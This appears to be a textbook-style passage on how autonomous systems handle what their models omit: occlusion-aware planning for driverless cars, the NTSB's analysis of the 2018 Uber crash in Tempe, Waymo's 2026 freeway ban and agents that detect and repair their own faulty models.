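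A program that learns normal behaviour from recordings does not need a list of parts or connections. In a 2025 competition to diagnose faults in the air supply of a combustion engine, the winning program used a neural network that had learned to reproduce readings from a healthy engine. The program flagged readings that the network reproduced badly as possible faults, then filtered out those that did not persist. On a spacecraft, such a detector could detect an interaction fault that no model lists, but it could also raise an alarm when a healthy spacecraft did something new. The alarm would not identify the cause, so the agent would still have to work out from its prediction errors what to change in its model.

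## Driving safely past what the sensors cannot see

A diagnostic program can look for the cause of a failure after it happens, but a driverless car may not have time to respond effectively once a child runs out from behind a parked van. The car must therefore allow for a hidden child before its sensors detect one.

A car's motion planner is the program that chooses the car's path and speed. A simple planner checks each candidate path against the objects the sensors have detected. The sensors have detected nothing behind the van, so the planner treats that space as empty. The hospital robot made the same closed-world assumption when it treated the north corridor as clear because nobody had reported a bed there.

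Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, describe three collisions between Waymo's driverless cars and road users they could not see. In San Francisco, one car collided with a car behind a city bus in October 2023, and another struck a cyclist behind a delivery truck in February 2024. In Phoenix in April 2024, an SUV hid a vehicle that was turning across the Waymo car's path. The injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame. (In the 2018 Tempe crash, by contrast, the sensors had the pedestrian in view.)

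### Stopping within the visible distance

Suppose a car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it travels v/2 metres while reacting and v²/12 metres while braking. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, that makes 6.9 + 16.1 = 23 metres. If a person steps into its path from behind a van 15 metres ahead, the car is still doing about 35 km/h when it hits them. To be sure of stopping, it needs

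v/2 + v²/12 ≤ 15

which gives a top speed of 10.7 m/s, or about 39 km/h.

If the car still cannot see behind the van as it approaches, the limit keeps falling, to 30 km/h at 10 metres and 19 km/h at 5 metres. A car that reached the 15-metre point at 39 km/h and then kept exactly to the limit would have to start braking at 4.7 m/s², close to an emergency stop, even though nobody has appeared. The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that a person is in the car's path the instant they become visible. A better planner works out where a hidden person could be at each moment.

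### Placing road users at the edge of the visible area

Althoff and Magdici (2016), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, computed a reachable set for each road user, which contains every position it could get to. They chose sets because a planner can use them to prove that a manoeuvre is free of collisions, whereas it can only use probabilities to estimate the risk. Their formulas needed an exact starting position and speed, which a car has only for road users it can see. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, extended the method to hidden road users.

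In one simulation, a car drives down a side road at 9 m/s to join a main road with a speed limit of 14 m/s. A container on the corner hides the main road to the east until the car is about 2 metres from joining it. The planner outlines the area its sensors can see and finds the points where this outline crosses lanes on its map. It ignores points where traffic would be leaving the visible area, or where the lane never meets the car's route. At each remaining point, it places an imaginary vehicle, which later papers call a phantom.

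The position, heading and speed of a hidden vehicle are unknown, so the planner gives the phantom a range of starting states. It may be anywhere across the lane, point up to 22.5 degrees to either side of the direction of traffic, and travel at any speed from zero to 15.4 m/s, which is 10 percent over the limit.

The planner then computes the phantom's reachable set. A vehicle that starts at position s with velocity v, and never accelerates or brakes by more than a, must be within this distance of the point s + vt after t seconds:

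½at²

The planner covers all the starting states with one polygon. It also calculates that the phantom could travel about 35 metres along the lane in 2.25 seconds without exceeding its top speed. A vehicle that obeys both limits must lie in both sets, so the planner needs to avoid only their overlap. The sets are deliberately a little too large, which may slow the car down needlessly but cannot make the planner miss a collision.

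Finally, the planner tests a candidate trajectory made up of 0.1 seconds of the intended driving followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, such as a stop. It accepts the candidate only if neither part touches the reachable set of any road user, visible or imaginary.

Without phantoms, the simulated car kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then detected a vehicle on the main road and braked as hard as it could. This was too late if the other driver failed to react, was speeding by 10 percent or was on a wet road. With phantoms, the car slowed early and stopped to give way. If the main road had been empty, it would have slowed to about 2.4 m/s, used its sensors to check past the container and driven on.

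### Keeping a safe way out

The car repeats this test every 0.1 seconds. If it finds an acceptable candidate, it drives the first part and has a new fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve. If it finds none, it carries out the manoeuvre it verified in the previous round. By induction, a car that starts with a safe way out always has one.

Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops halfway across a main road blocks other traffic, so Orzechowski and colleagues accept a full stop only where the car is not joining or crossing other lanes. When the car does join or cross lanes, they require it to enter with enough time to spare.

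Nyberg and colleagues show why the planner should take the fail-safe check into account from the start. In their simulation, a car travels at 14 m/s towards a crest that cuts its view from 50 metres to 15. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop for a stationary car just over the crest. When they added a separate safety check to this planner, the check changed nothing for 2 seconds and then triggered an emergency stop, whether or not there was a car. If the road was empty, the planner then accelerated hard until the check intervened again. Their own planner plans for an empty road, but considers only plans that leave a fallback if a vehicle appears. It slowed down gently before the crest, and the safety check never had to intervene.

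### What the proof covers

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for what they call legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Another driver can still hit a legally safe car from behind.

This guarantee has the form "if A, then P", like the hospital robot's. P is that the car's trajectory meets no other road user, apart from those who would be to blame. A includes that the car starts with a safe fallback, that its sensors detect everything in the area it counts as visible, and that it brakes as modelled. A also includes limits on everyone else. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, list their default values:

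| Road user | Top speed | Acceleration and braking | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, truck, bus or motorcycle | 1.2 times the speed limit | 8 m/s² | Stays on the road, drives forwards and gives way when required |
| Cyclist | 12 m/s | 3.5 m/s² | As for motor vehicles |
| Pedestrian | 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | May set off in any direction, but enters the road only where the model allows it |

Orzechowski and colleagues place no phantom in a lane whose traffic must give way to the car, so their proof does not cover a hidden driver who ignores a give-way sign.

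Koschi and Althoff recorded how often real road users broke the limits during four 17-kilometre drives around Munich. Their program had to raise the acceleration limit for 0.03 percent of motor vehicles but 6.9 percent of 15,650 pedestrians. It raised the speed limit for 5.8 percent of the pedestrians, in one case to 6.8 m/s. They attribute most violations of all kinds to measurement errors and gaps in the map, but some were real.

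When a visible road user breaks a limit, the program relaxes that limit for them and predicts a larger set. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the software tool based on this method, does the same. But the program cannot make this adjustment for a hidden person, because it cannot see that they are running. The car in the stopping example needs 2.3 seconds to stop from 39 km/h. In that time a phantom pedestrian covers at most 4.6 metres, but a child running at 4 m/s covers 9.2 metres.

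The Munich drives also tested whether a planner could find safe trajectories among so many sets, and it failed in only a few situations across 29,818 planning steps. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how the planner would cope with parked vans, because the researchers treated a fixed rectangle of 100 by 60 metres as the visible area and ignored anything inside it that blocked the view. They also computed the trajectories after the drives, because they did not yet have permission to let the program steer on public roads.

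### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, choose the limits differently in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines safe distances between road users and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. A road user who fails to respond properly is responsible for any accident that follows.

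They considered assuming the worst about every hidden place and rejected it. If a building hides a main road and a hidden car could be travelling at any speed, some possible speed would always make joining the road dangerous, so a car could never join. On a motorway, a car doing 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. If a stationary vehicle might be hidden just beyond the car in front, the driver would have to stay 45 metres behind that car, but drivers routinely keep a shorter gap.

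Under RSS, a car must therefore allow for a hidden road user at any position and any possible speed, except in two kinds of situation that the model defines as unreasonable. In the first, the hidden road user is moving faster or slower than the limits set for that place, which depend on the road layout and on who has priority. The second could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules. On the motorway, for example, a car may assume that there is no stationary vehicle just beyond the car in front, because if there were, the driver in front would already have failed to brake. The normal rules apply to a road user as soon as they come into view.

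Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every road user follows these rules. The proof guarantees much less on a street where one person breaks them. For example, the driver in front might swerve round a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the car behind might hit that vehicle. RSS does not clearly make anyone responsible, because the car behind acted on a permitted assumption and the driver who swerved was not in the collision.

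RSS also lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step out in front of it. On that assumption, the car in the stopping example may pass the van at 50 km/h. If a child does run out 15 metres ahead, the car hits the child at 35 km/h without breaking a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values of such limits to be settled with regulators, who could require cars to expect children in residential streets. The right values depend on how much delay people will accept to prevent an injury, which cannot be worked out mathematically.

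### The objection that cautious cars freeze

Many researchers object that worst-case reasoning makes cars drive too slowly. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early planners that assumed an infinitely long vehicle might emerge from a hidden area at top speed. The paper warns that such caution can cause deadlocks in dense traffic, and can even be dangerous because other drivers do not expect it. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also finds planning with reachable sets too conservative, because it overestimates the risk.

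Orzechowski and colleagues accept some of this delay because they want developers to make cars safe first and then improve comfort and traffic flow. They note that their simulated car slowed down at blind junctions, where real roads usually have at least a stop line. Althoff told TUM, in *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, that the safety module did not make the car drive any worse in simulations of everyday traffic. He helped develop the method, and his statement does not show that hidden areas never disrupt traffic flow. A long row of parked vans beside a narrow lane is harder than a single blind junction because the car has to slow down for the whole row. Several methods reduce the delay by ruling out some possibilities.

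### Remembering what was empty

A planner that uses only current observations cannot rule out hidden vehicles on the basis that the street was empty two seconds ago. Wang, Burger and Stiller's *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas* describes a program that uses these earlier observations. When part of a lane disappears from view, the program lists every combination of position and speed that a hidden vehicle could have, in steps of 0.2 metres and 1 m/s. It projects them forward in time, allowing for braking at up to 4 m/s² and acceleration at up to 3 m/s². It then deletes any combination that would put a vehicle where the sensors now show there is none.

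Fast vehicles drop off the list early because they would already have come into view. In simulation, the program eliminated almost every possibility in about 3.5 seconds when the car joined a main road past an obstacle, and in about 2.5 seconds at a junction where a slow vehicle blocked the view. In both cases the car braked less than it did with Orzechowski and colleagues' method, under the same guarantee. To check that the list was complete, the researchers simulated 1,000 hidden vehicles that accelerated and braked at random. The list always covered those still out of sight.

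The method works well for a short gap behind a pole, a bush or a vehicle, where the car can watch both ends. It gives no advantage at the corner of a wall, because new vehicles can enter the hidden stretch from the far end. It also assumes that hidden vehicles never reverse. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies a stricter test. It keeps a hidden state only if it can construct a path to it that obeys the map, respects the vehicle's physical limits and would not have appeared in earlier observations.

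### Estimating who is likely to be there

A planner can also slow down in proportion to the chance that a hidden pedestrian will appear. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2021) estimates this chance from the cars and pedestrians in view and uses it to control speed. In simulations with randomly placed parked cars and pedestrians, the controller was safer and more comfortable than several that imitated common driving styles. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) trains a network to map the risk from hidden road users. Traffic recordings contain few suitable examples, so the training data also include synthetic ones.

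These methods no longer provide the guarantee. Suppose the chance that someone steps out from behind a given van is 1 in 10,000, and a planner treats that as negligible. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 100 vans a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

Probabilities are safer to use for improving comfort than for ensuring safety. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier planner that always keeps the car able to stop safely but does not slow down in advance if a hidden vehicle is unlikely. Its designers would rather have one hard stop than 100 unnecessary gentle ones. This seems the best use of probability here, because a wrong estimate causes an uncomfortable ride rather than a collision, as long as the assumed limits hold.

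### Moving to see more

Drivers stuck behind a truck often edge sideways to look past it. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) presents a planner that can do this. Zhang and Fisac argue that avoiding every place a hidden vehicle might reach is too cautious, because the car can react once it sees the vehicle.

The method models the problem as a game against a hidden opponent who can see everything and is trying to hit the car. In some combinations of positions and speeds, the opponent can force a collision whatever the car does. The planner accepts a path only if no opponent could bring about one of these combinations before coming into view. The car may therefore edge out from behind a truck as long as it could still escape from anyone it discovers. The guarantee allows for only one such opponent in each planning cycle, so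 the car still has to avoid everywhere that any other hidden road users could reach.

Moving sideways also gives a hidden person further to walk. Suppose a person comes out from behind the van at 2 m/s, and the car starts to react as soon as they pass the van's side. If the car's path is 1.5 metres from the van, the person reaches it after T = 0.75 seconds. The car will not run into them if it can either stop short or get its front past before they arrive. One of these is possible at every distance if

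v/2 + v²/12 ≤ vT, or v ≤ 12(T − 0.5)

The limit is 3 m/s, or 11 km/h. If the car moves one metre further out, T rises to 1.25 seconds and the limit to 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. (The person could still walk into the side of the car.)

*OcclusionCBF* (2026) adds a filter that adjusts a planner's commands in this way. In a test with small wheeled robots, one robot approached a crossing while a wall hid another. With a filter that ignored hidden obstacles, the robot reacted too late and the two collided. With the new filter, it steered away from the hidden area before detecting anything and reached its goal. The proof covers every hidden motion that the filter's prediction includes.

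Cars could also detect what is hidden from their own sensors by sharing sensor data with each other. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* that this would in theory remove the risk from occlusion if every vehicle took part. But the benefit becomes substantial only when 75 to 90 percent of vehicles do, so the first cars with this equipment will still need the other methods.

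### Assumptions that remain closed

All the planners with a guarantee assume that anybody out of sight belongs to a known class, rather than that nobody is there. This is a large improvement, and as with the hospital robot's obstacles, a broad class can include things that nobody foresaw. A runaway pram is covered if it emerges where the planner has placed a phantom pedestrian and rolls no faster than 2 m/s, but a deer running out of a wood probably isn't. Koschi and Althoff include pedestrians, five kinds of vehicle and stationary obstacles. Their program places phantoms only where the edge of the visible area crosses a lane or footpath on its map, so if people may come out of a doorway, someone has to add it to the map.

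Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car detects everything within its line of sight. They suggest relaxing this assumption by treating a narrow strip inside the edge of the visible area as hidden. This would help with a cyclist half concealed by a truck, but not with one the software overlooks in the middle of the road.

A wet road can also invalidate the proof, as the wet floor did for the hospital robot. If it halves the braking in the stopping example to 3 m/s², the safe speed 15 metres from the van is 29 km/h. A planner that still assumes 6 m/s² will allow 39 km/h, and the car will hit the person at 27 km/h.

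## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it did not predict that she would enter the car's lane until she was already in it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash largely from data that Uber's software recorded. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added a lidar (a laser scanner), radars, cameras and its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling in the right-hand through lane at about the speed limit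 of 72 km/h, on a dry, lit road. The woman was crossing from the median on the car's left, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

### The last six seconds

The table shows how the software classified the woman and the path it predicted for her. The software classified objects it could not identify as "other."

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Class | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
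| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's lane |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's lane |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's lane |
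| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 63 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

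The car had begun to slow down before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman.

### Why there was no predicted path into the lane

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, the software assigned each object a class and a goal typical of that class. It then combined the goal with the object's past positions to predict possible paths. If one of these paths crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan.

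The car's software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it might predict a path from the person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's past positions.

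At 5.2 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as a new object of class "other", so it predicted that she would stay where she was. At 4.2 seconds it reclassified her as a vehicle, which erased her tracking history and made her appear stationary again. By 3.9 seconds she had a short history as a vehicle, but the software assumed that vehicles follow their lanes, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car. The next change of class erased her history again, and the same thing happened when the software reclassified her as a bicycle. None of these predictions placed her in the car's lane.

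She was about 3 metres from the edge of the median 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 3.9 seconds she was about 6 metres from it and had just entered the left through lane, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed she would cross the 4.1-metre lane in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the impact, which agrees well with the recorded data. Software that had kept her earlier positions could have predicted this at 3.9 seconds, when the car was 74 metres away. The car needed only about 42 metres to stop, even within Uber's braking limits.

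The software made a closed-world assumption about goals by treating those on its list as the only ones an object could have. It also predicted that an object it could not identify, which it classed as "other", would stay still, whereas a diagnostic program's unknown mode allows any behaviour. Worst-case prediction would have allowed for sideways movement. The crossing was an assumption-breaking novelty rather than an out-of-vocabulary one, because the software could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed.

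Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks were not new to Uber's staff. Operators told investigators that they routinely met them, and Uber trained its operators for this on a closed course, with motorised dummies as pedestrians. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argued in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* that any process for identifying hazards should have exposed the unsuitable object categories. That seems right, because the information those categories lacked was already in Uber's training programme.

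It is less clear why the software never classed the woman as a pedestrian. One passage in the NTSB report attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, while another treats it as the kind of recognition error any such system can make. If it was a recognition error, adding "cross the road here" to the list of pedestrian goals would not have been enough, because the software would still have given her the goals of a vehicle or a bicycle.

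### A second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

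After the delay, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

The car was about 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to 50 or 55 km/h. Uber raised its limit on changes in braking to 20 m/s³ after the crash, and immediate braking under that limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h. The delay made the crash worse, but removing it would probably not have prevented the collision, because the prediction had come too late.

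### The operator and the missing safeguards

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone had been streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

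The Board also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were that the woman crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

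In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green agrees with the NTSB that repeated, uneventful trips reduce vigilance, but argues that it should not then have named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. His criticism has some support in research the NTSB itself cites, which shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Still, watching television at the wheel is more than a lapse of attention, and Uber had banned phone use.

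The Board named the operator, but the software's model could also have been at fault. The Board also found that Uber failed to manage the risk from its software's limitations, including an inability to classify the woman and predict her path. The Board expected a system under development to make such errors, so it looked for other safeguards that would prevent an error from killing someone.

Uber had weakened several of these safeguards. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. About five months before the crash, Uber also went from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had no safety division, formal safety plan or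 dedicated safety manager.

Government oversight did little to make up for this. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with an operator inside. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the report, although 62 held testing permits in California alone.

### Which changes would have mattered

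The best evidence comes from tests of Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. In Volvo's simulations the system started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and slowing the car gave the woman time to get out of its way, so the system did not need to predict several seconds ahead where she intended to go.

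Uber tested its changes by running a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. The company reported that this version classed the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The new software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It also contained other changes, so the simulation does not show which ones improved the result. The simulation is also weak evidence of how it would handle other unlisted behaviour, because Uber tested the software on the crash that had prompted the changes.

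Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. It had removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department. It reported no increase in false alarms without the braking delay, but this is weak evidence of how the software would behave at 72 km/h.

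The additional safeguards help more with unforeseen events than the longer list of goals does. A new goal covers one behaviour Uber now knows about, but an independent braking system or an attentive operator can also help with behaviour nobody has listed.

### Standards for unknown hazards

Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The software worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes such cases from the system failures covered by an older series of standards, ISO 26262. The newer ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers unreasonable risk from hazards caused by a vehicle's insufficient specification or performance. Uber's specification was insufficient because its list of goals omitted crossing away from a crosswalk.

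ISO 21448 has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. For unknown hazardous scenarios, a developer has to evaluate the risk that remains after the safety measures (the residual risk). Validas' *What Is ISO 21448?* adds that when an unknown scenario becomes known, the developer has to update the cars to handle it.

Estimating the residual risk is hard because uneventful driving gives weak evidence about rare events. If n independent trips pass without a given event, one can be about 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3/n per trip. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had involved a dangerous failure to predict a pedestrian's path, the rate could have been as high as about 1 in 17,000 trips. The software may also have been less safe than its record suggests, because the operators may have prevented some collisions.

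UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL published in 2020, addresses the safety of the whole vehicle. When it was still a draft, the NTSB said it was meant to help developers build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The case would cover risk analysis, the design process and validation of the vehicle's autonomy. Reviewers can then ask why a developer believes its list of road-user behaviour is adequate. But the draft focused on finished vehicles, and the Board did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing, which is what Uber was doing in Tempe.

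Neither standard can list the unknown scenarios for a developer. ISO 21448 has been marked for revision since October 2025.

### Waymo and the closed freeway

Updating cars after a failure does not always prevent another. On 18 May 2026, Waymo's driverless cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. Restrictions and corrective actions followed, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). But on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to pass a highway patrol vehicle holding back traffic.

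California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction covers both public service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the United States. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, Fortune reported in November 2026.

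It is hard to tell whether Waymo's software failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and chose a bad path, because there is no public reconstruction as detailed as the one for Tempe. The cars may have treated a mapped lane as open because nothing in their model marked it as closed. The company knew about the hazard by November, but the earlier corrections had not covered every form a construction closure could take.

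Because California had issued Waymo's permits, it could restrict them before anyone was hurt, whereas Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after a death. California's restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. It was still in force on 18 November 2026, and there was no news by early December that the state had lifted it.

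## Noticing that a model is wrong and repairing it

Uber and Waymo changed their cars' software after people investigated what went wrong. Holder and colleagues contrast this with agents that have to notice a change and adapt to it themselves, with little time and few observations. Such an agent makes predictions with its model and treats a failed prediction as evidence that the model may be wrong.

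Noticing and repairing a wrong model goes further than replanning. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* that replanning methods usually assume the model is accurate enough and that a plan failed because of noise or a rare event. If a robot's brakes have worn down, a new plan based on the old braking figure will fail the same way as the last one.

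### A robot with worn brakes

The hospital robot's model says that its brakes take 1 metre per second off its speed every second. After a year of use, the true figure is 0.8. The model already has a term for braking, so the robot can repair it by changing one number. The repair takes seven steps:

1. **Predict.** The robot is driving at 1 metre per second, and its model predicts that it will stop in 0.5 metres.
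2. **Compare.** It actually stops in 0.625 metres.
3. **Rule out noise.** Its measurements are usually accurate to 3 centimetres, so an error of 12.5 centimetres is probably real. But the cause could be temporary, such as an unusually heavy load, so the robot waits to see whether the error recurs.
4. **Propose a cause.** Weaker brakes would explain the longer distance. So would good brakes and a faulty speedometer, if the robot had really been driving at 1.12 metres per second. With weak brakes the stop takes 1.25 seconds, and with the faulty speedometer it takes 1.12, so a clock can settle the question.
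5. **Change the model.** The robot sets its braking figure to 0.8.
6. **Replan.** If people may approach at 2 metres per second, the robot now needs a gap of more than 3.125 metres to stop in time, instead of 2.5.
7. **Check.** The robot predicts its next stop with the new figure and measures again. It needs a fresh stop for this, because it chose the figure to fit the old ones.

The same procedure can produce a repair that fits the observations for the wrong reason. In the mopped corridor, the robot would measure a braking figure of 0.4 and adopt it. Its predictions would then be right in that corridor but wrong in every dry one. If its model has no term for grip, the robot could keep changing the figure back and forth as floors get wet and dry.

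### How many surprises should raise an alarm

Step 3 involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose the robot checks its predictions once per episode (one delivery round). The check signals a mismatch in 2 percent of episodes when nothing has changed, and in 60 percent of episodes after a real change.

If the robot raises an alarm at the first signal, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 normal episodes is

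1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

The mean delay after a real change is 1/0.6, or 1.7 episodes, counting the one that raises the alarm.

Now suppose the robot waits for two signals in a row. Two given episodes both produce a false signal with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. There are 99 neighbouring pairs in 100 episodes, so the chance of a false alarm is about 4 percent. To find the mean delay E, consider how the first episodes after the change can go. With probability 0.4 the first gives no signal, and the robot has used one episode and starts again. With probability 0.24 a signal is followed by none, which uses two. With probability 0.36 there are two signals and the wait is over. Therefore

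E = 0.4(1 + E) + 0.24(2 + E) + 0.36 × 2

which gives E = 4.4 episodes.

| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm in 100 episodes | Mean delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 87% | 1.7 |
| Two signals within three episodes | 7% | 3.7 |
| Two signals in a row | 4% | 4.4 |
| Four signals in a row | 0.002% | 16.8 |

These figures assume that false signals are independent, which is often untrue. For example, a smear on the scanner may cause errors for several rounds until someone wipes it off. If the overall rate is still 2 percent but each false signal has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, the two-in-a-row rule gives a false alarm in about 40 percent of 100-episode periods.

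A designer can use different rules for different responses. After a single signal, the robot could drive slowly on its next round, which would slow about two rounds in every hundred if nothing had changed. It could wait for a second signal before changing its model, because a wrong change affects every later plan.

### HYDRA searches for a change that fits

Mohan and colleagues built HYDRA, a system that diagnoses faults in the agent's own model as a diagnostic program would diagnose a faulty machine. One of those colleagues, Johan de Kleer, had helped build the diagnostic programs GDE and Sherlock. HYDRA plans in PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can also describe events and continuous processes outside the agent's control, such as a ball falling under gravity.

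Three monitors check for signs that the agent's model is wrong. The first reports objects that the agent cannot classify. The second simulates the agent's plan in that model and compares the result with what happened. The third uses a neural network, trained in the unchanged world, to predict the reward for each action, and reports when the actual reward differs.

The second monitor calculates an inconsistency score:

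C = (1/n) × Σ γⁱdᵢ

Here n is the number of states compared, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and observed states at step i. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, so later differences count for less. Without the discount, small measurement and rounding errors that build up over time could dominate the score.

If the score exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for a repair. Its designers supply a set of basic changes, such as adding a fixed amount to one quantity in the model. HYDRA applies a change, simulates the same plan again and recalculates the score. It can combine several changes, and it stops when the score drops below the threshold.

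For example, suppose the robot with worn brakes records speeds of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 metres per second when it starts to brake, 0.5 seconds later and 1 second later. Let γ be 0.9 and the threshold 0.01. Each basic change raises or lowers either the braking figure or the starting speed by 0.1.

| Change to the model | Predicted speeds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.084 |
| Starting speed up by 0.1 | 1.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.060 |
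| Braking down by 0.1 | 1, 0.55, 0.1 | 0.042 |
| Braking down by 0.1 twice | 1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0 |

Lowering the braking figure improves the fit most, so the search lowers it again and finds a perfect fit. A technician who reads "braking: 1.0 to 0.8" in the robot's log knows what to inspect. Mohan and colleagues consider this a major advantage over retraining a neural network, whose changes are hard to interpret.

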